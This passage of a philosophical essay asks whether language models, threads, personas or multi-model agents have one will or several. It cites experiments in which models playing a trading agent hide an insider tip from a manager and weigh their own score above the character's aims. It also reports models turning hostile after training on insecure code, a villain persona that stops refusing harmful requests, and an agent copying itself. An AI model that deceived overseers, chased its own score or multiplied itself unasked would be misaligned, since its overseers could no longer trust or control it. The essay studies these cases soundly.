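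A system that adds scores, compares the worst ones or pools probabilities therefore has one will with many aims. It may calculate each score in a separate part, but two wills would have to be exercised separately, and no part of this system settles anything until the rule combines the results. A system that gives each subagent a veto comes closer to having two wills. Either subagent can keep the current timetable without the other's help, but neither can change it alone, so each has at best half of a power to choose. If the subagents also have their own judgements and can bargain, as John and David do, they look like two bearers who share control of a timetable.

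An example of one bearer with two wills would have to be something like a hospital robot with two planning programs. Each planner has its own records and its own ranking of errands, and each can drive the robot while the other is switched off. When both are on and select different errands, the robot may set off for the pharmacy and turn back halfway. The planners then meet every condition for one bearer having two wills except, perhaps, that both belong to the same bearer. Sharing wheels and a battery isn't enough to establish that, since two passengers can share a car and remain separate agents.

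Engineers could make the robot more unified by having each planner weigh the other's reasons, but this would leave it with one centre of decision. They could instead keep the planners separate and have each treat everything the robot does as its own action, without being able to tell itself apart from the other. The robot would then resemble a split-brain patient as Schechter describes one. If Schechter is right about what unites a person, this may be a way to build one bearer with two wills. A critic will object that the engineers have built two choosers and given both the false belief that there is only one.

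## Do language-model systems have one will, several or none?

Nobody wrote the rule that determines a language model's output, so we can't count its wills by reading its program, as we could for the timetable. A *language model* learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A separate step picks one token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. Then the model runs again. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

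Suppose the patient asks a chatbot whether to have her operation, and it urges her to go ahead. Her sister describes the same case to the same chatbot in a separate conversation, and it urges delay. This could be one chooser with opposed wills, two choosers who disagree, or a machine that has chosen nothing.

### Is there a will to count?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will. A system must act on something like beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its goals must make the difference to what it does. The test is whether treating the system as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than treating it as a mechanism. A thermostat fails because a mechanical explanation covers everything it does. List does not claim that any current system passes. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*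 presents a 2025 paper in which Martela goes further, arguing that agents built on language models already have "functional free will".

A chatbot does nothing until someone writes to it, but List doesn't count this against its being an agent. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. A will understood as a power can be dormant in the same way.

The condition that an agent have alternatives is harder to meet. List grants that a computer's circuits may be deterministic, but says that a description of its beliefs and goals can still leave several actions open, because many states of the circuits fit that description. Scotus and Steward wanted more than this, since they thought the choice stays open even given every detail of what came before it. List could reply that we credit people with choices without checking every detail of their brains.

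Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the randomness in picking tokens does not give a model a choice between alternatives, and that a model neither acts for reasons nor owns its outputs as commitments. An experiment by Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, supports the point about randomness. Shkolnikov gave two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, records and asked yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a log with seven warnings had more than five. He measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the program picked either. The program sometimes picked the false answer even though the model had ranked the true one higher. A random selector with no access to the truth gave false answers about 53 per cent of the time, though the models ranked the true answer higher in most cases.

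So variation in a model's answers is no more evidence of choice than the random decay of a radium atom. But this is an objection only to locating the will in the step that picks each token. If an engineer makes the program always take the most likely token, the model's ranking determines the answer, much as the intellectualists thought that Peter's final judgement determined his choice.

Choosing for reasons also seems to require intentions that guide later steps. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that language models can plausibly have even the intentions their words would need to mean anything. There is some evidence against this. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before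 Claude began the line, which ended with that word. The pattern steered the line and brought about what it represented, which is much of what an intention does.

A chatbot's reports about its own decisions are weaker evidence. Shkolnikov told Gemma and Qwen to choose secretly from ten options and to reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so each model was in the same state every time, but its later answers ranged over all ten options. It had therefore not settled on one in advance. When the text stated a secret choice, both models recovered it in all 160 trials of one test. So a chatbot that claims to have decided earlier may be deciding only as it answers.

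The case for desires is stronger for a *language agent*, a language model connected to a memory and a planning routine. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them for ideas and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief and desire imply that such an agent has both, though a theory that ties desire to feeling pleasure may not.

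### Whose objective is it?

The Smallville agent's goal of having a party came from a description someone had written for it. Shkolnikov counts a system as an agent only if an objective of its own drives what it does. He knows of no experiment in which deceptive behaviour establishes that a model is an agent in this sense. In each experiment, the objective could have come from the prompt, the training text or the surrounding software. His claim covers only deception, so it leaves open whether other behaviour could establish that a model is an agent.

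In one of his tests, the models played Alpha, an automated trader that had traded on an inside tip and had to report to its manager. In some runs, the prompt gave Alpha the aim of keeping its gains and warned that it would lose them if it named its source. In others, the prompt also told Alpha to attribute the trade to public analysis. Adding this instruction raised the models' preference for hiding the tip by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

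Shkolnikov's results are a good reason not to treat a character's goal as the model's own. His standard for agency is more doubtful. The patient got her wish to live from evolution and many of her values from her parents, but they are still hers. Shkolnikov himself accepts that bacteria have biological objectives, which presumably came from natural selection. A better test seems to be whether an objective persists when the prompt changes.

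Some dispositions belong to the model itself. Beckmann and Butlin report that Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to 50 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, though nobody had asked for such answers in the prompt. Versions trained on secure code gave none. The disposition came from training, as a person's habits come from upbringing, and it belonged to the model at least as much as those habits belong to the person. Whether it amounts to an objective is less clear, since a model can give such answers on many topics without aiming at anything.

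### What would have the will?

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) complains that discussions of whether "the AI" thinks or intends something rarely examine what would be doing the thinking or intending. The weights are an obvious candidate, because both the patient's conversation and her sister's depend on them. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects this answer. The weights define an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and the same model behaves too differently in different settings to have one coherent character. A piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because machines in New York, Texas and California may take turns at one conversation, and one machine may handle many at once.

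In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers the view that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the *thread*, the continuing conversation with its memory. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-desires", meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had desires, whether or not it does. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* borrows his comparison with a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which runs on computers around the world, and concludes that virtual things are no less real than everyday ones.

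Beckmann and Butlin favour a slightly different candidate, the *virtual instance*, meaning one model as it runs in one conversation. The two views disagree when a company switches models partway through. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them later. A new model can't use the old one's results, so it must compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came halfway through the line about the carrot, the plan to end it with "rabbit" might be lost, and the new model might end it with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other.

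Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects both candidates. He thinks little more than the transcript connects one step to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. The stored results are a reasonable objection, because they carry plans and other information that the transcript doesn't spell out. Birch could reply that the same model can rebuild these results from the transcript, so they add nothing that the transcript and the weights don't already determine. But results that could be rebuilt can still guide the next step. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also opposes Birch, arguing that the characters we talk to are real and that we can make sense of them as having minds.

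Suppose the company switches the patient's conversation from model A to model B, while her sister talks only to model A. The number of bearers then depends on which candidate we use.

| What the bearer is | Number of bearers in the two conversations |
|---|---|
| The weights | Two, one for each model |
| The hardware | As many as the machines involved |
| The virtual instance | Three |
| The thread | Two |
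| The model with its memory and tools | Two, if each woman's chatbot has its own memory and keeps it through the switch |

Even a single thread can split. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that a user can return to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction. The patient could then have two continuations of the same conversation, one for surgery and one against. As with Aristotle's divided insect, we needn't suppose there were two wills before the split.

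Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask how the law should count AI agents. In their example, an agent speeds up someone's internet connection by making seventeen copies of itself, which could count as eighteen agents or one. A court might need only what they call thin identity, which ties each action to a responsible human. To deter the AI systems themselves, it would also need thick identity, which picks out lasting units with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues say that goals don't reliably belong to a model, an instance or a thread, because agents in a cluster may share goals or compete. They propose corporations run by AI systems and owned by humans. The AI managers would have to guard the corporation's money and computing power, so they would share control only with systems that had the same goals.

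If this worked, the corporation might become a single centre of decision. But the law would have helped to create that centre, so its existence would not be evidence of how many wills the agents had before.

### One model with several personas

A chatbot can also change character during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin use *persona* for a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character, such as the helpful assistant that companies train chatbots to be. They describe a study by Lu and colleagues (2026), who asked three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the assistant, to roles like ghost and demon. During a conversation with repeated questions about a model's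 own experience, the model's activity drifted away from the assistant end and it began to say that it was conscious. When the researchers held its activity near the assistant end, the model stopped saying this.

A model's preferences seem to change with its persona. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that indicates how much it favours a task. In the assistant persona, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing.

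Beckmann and Butlin think that each persona might be a separate mind, though they consider the virtual instance an equally serious candidate. If personas are minds, a conversation that drifts from one persona to another involves two minds, one after the other. But the same direction in the model's activations tracks preferences in both personas, which suggests a single power of preferring that is used in two ways. Beckmann and Butlin themselves suggest that personas may share most of their machinery.

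The personas also affect each other. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had begun presenting itself as conscious. They altered only what the model had stored from its own earlier replies, shifting it by about 15 per cent towards the assistant persona. They asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change, and a "language model" every time with it. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a model's character depends partly on what it has stored from earlier turns. A new persona can draw on what was stored under the old one, much as dissociative identities may share memories.

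### Conflicting objectives and the wording of questions

Different objectives can also affect a model at the same time. In another test, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that the experiment would score their own performance separately. He then made the two conflict, for example by having concealment preserve Alpha's gains but lower the model's score. The model's own score affected its answers more than Alpha's gains did, by about 6 percentage points compared with 1 for Gemma, and 11 compared with 3 for Qwen. When the two directly conflicted, the models' preferences moved towards their own score by about 5 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen.

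Shkolnikov calls these results exploratory, partly because the stakes weren't comparable. If they hold up, they suggest a single centre of decision, since both objectives shifted the probabilities of the same two answers and competed as the patient's dread and hope do.

When a role conflicts with a model's persona, either can prevail. Beckmann and Butlin report that when the helpful assistant plays Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, it still refuses harmful requests. So playing a villain need not give the model a villain's will alongside its own. But a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not refuse.

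Shkolnikov also gives a reason to distrust large numbers in experiments on preferences. His models favoured hiding the tip more strongly when Amy didn't already know about it. Her ignorance made a difference of 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when it was framed negatively. A critic can fairly say that the larger figures are partly due to the framing of the question.

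But the effect had the same direction under both framings, so wording does not explain all of it. People's answers also depend on how we phrase a question, but we don't infer from this that they have no will, or that they have two wills when two questionnaires give different results.

### The four grades

We can ask how independent these candidates would be if we suppose, for the sake of argument, that they are wills at all.

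| Possible pair of wills | Distinct? | Can each choose without the other? | Can they oppose each other? | Is each undetermined by the other? | Do they have one bearer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objectives in one prompt | No | No | No, they are inputs to one choice | No | Yes |
| Two personas in one conversation | Probably not | Only by taking turns | In preferences, but not shown at the same moment | Not settled, though the earlier can influence the later | Yes, if the bearer is the instance or thread |
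| Two conversations with one model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they exchange messages | Only if the bearer is the weights |
| Two models in one agent | Yes | If the software allows it | If the software allows it | If the software allows it | Disputed |

The patient's conversation and her sister's come closest to full independence. Either can continue after the other ends, they can contain opposite advice about the same operation, and nothing said in one affects the other. Separate runs can influence each other if they exchange messages, as models did in a cybersecurity test that Shkolnikov describes. But this doesn't make them a single chooser, just as people who exchange messages still choose separately.

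The two conversations therefore look like separate bearers with one will each. The weights give both conversations the same kind of power, as human nature does for Peter and Paul, but they don't make the choices in one conversation belong to the other. Identical twins have the same genes, but we don't say that the genes have two wills. Someone who holds that the weights are the bearer gets one bearer with two independent wills, or with millions, but has to explain how opposite choices could belong to an unchanging set of numbers.

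An agent that contains two models is a more promising case of two wills. Arbel and colleagues note that a "single" agent today is often an ensemble of instances based on several models. If each model kept its own plans and could use the agent's tools without the other's approval, the agent would resemble the hospital robot with two planners. Sharing tools and an account would not make the models one bearer, just as sharing a battery does not make the planners one. None of these experiments tested whether two models in one agent can reach opposite decisions at the same time, or whether each would treat the other's actions as its own.
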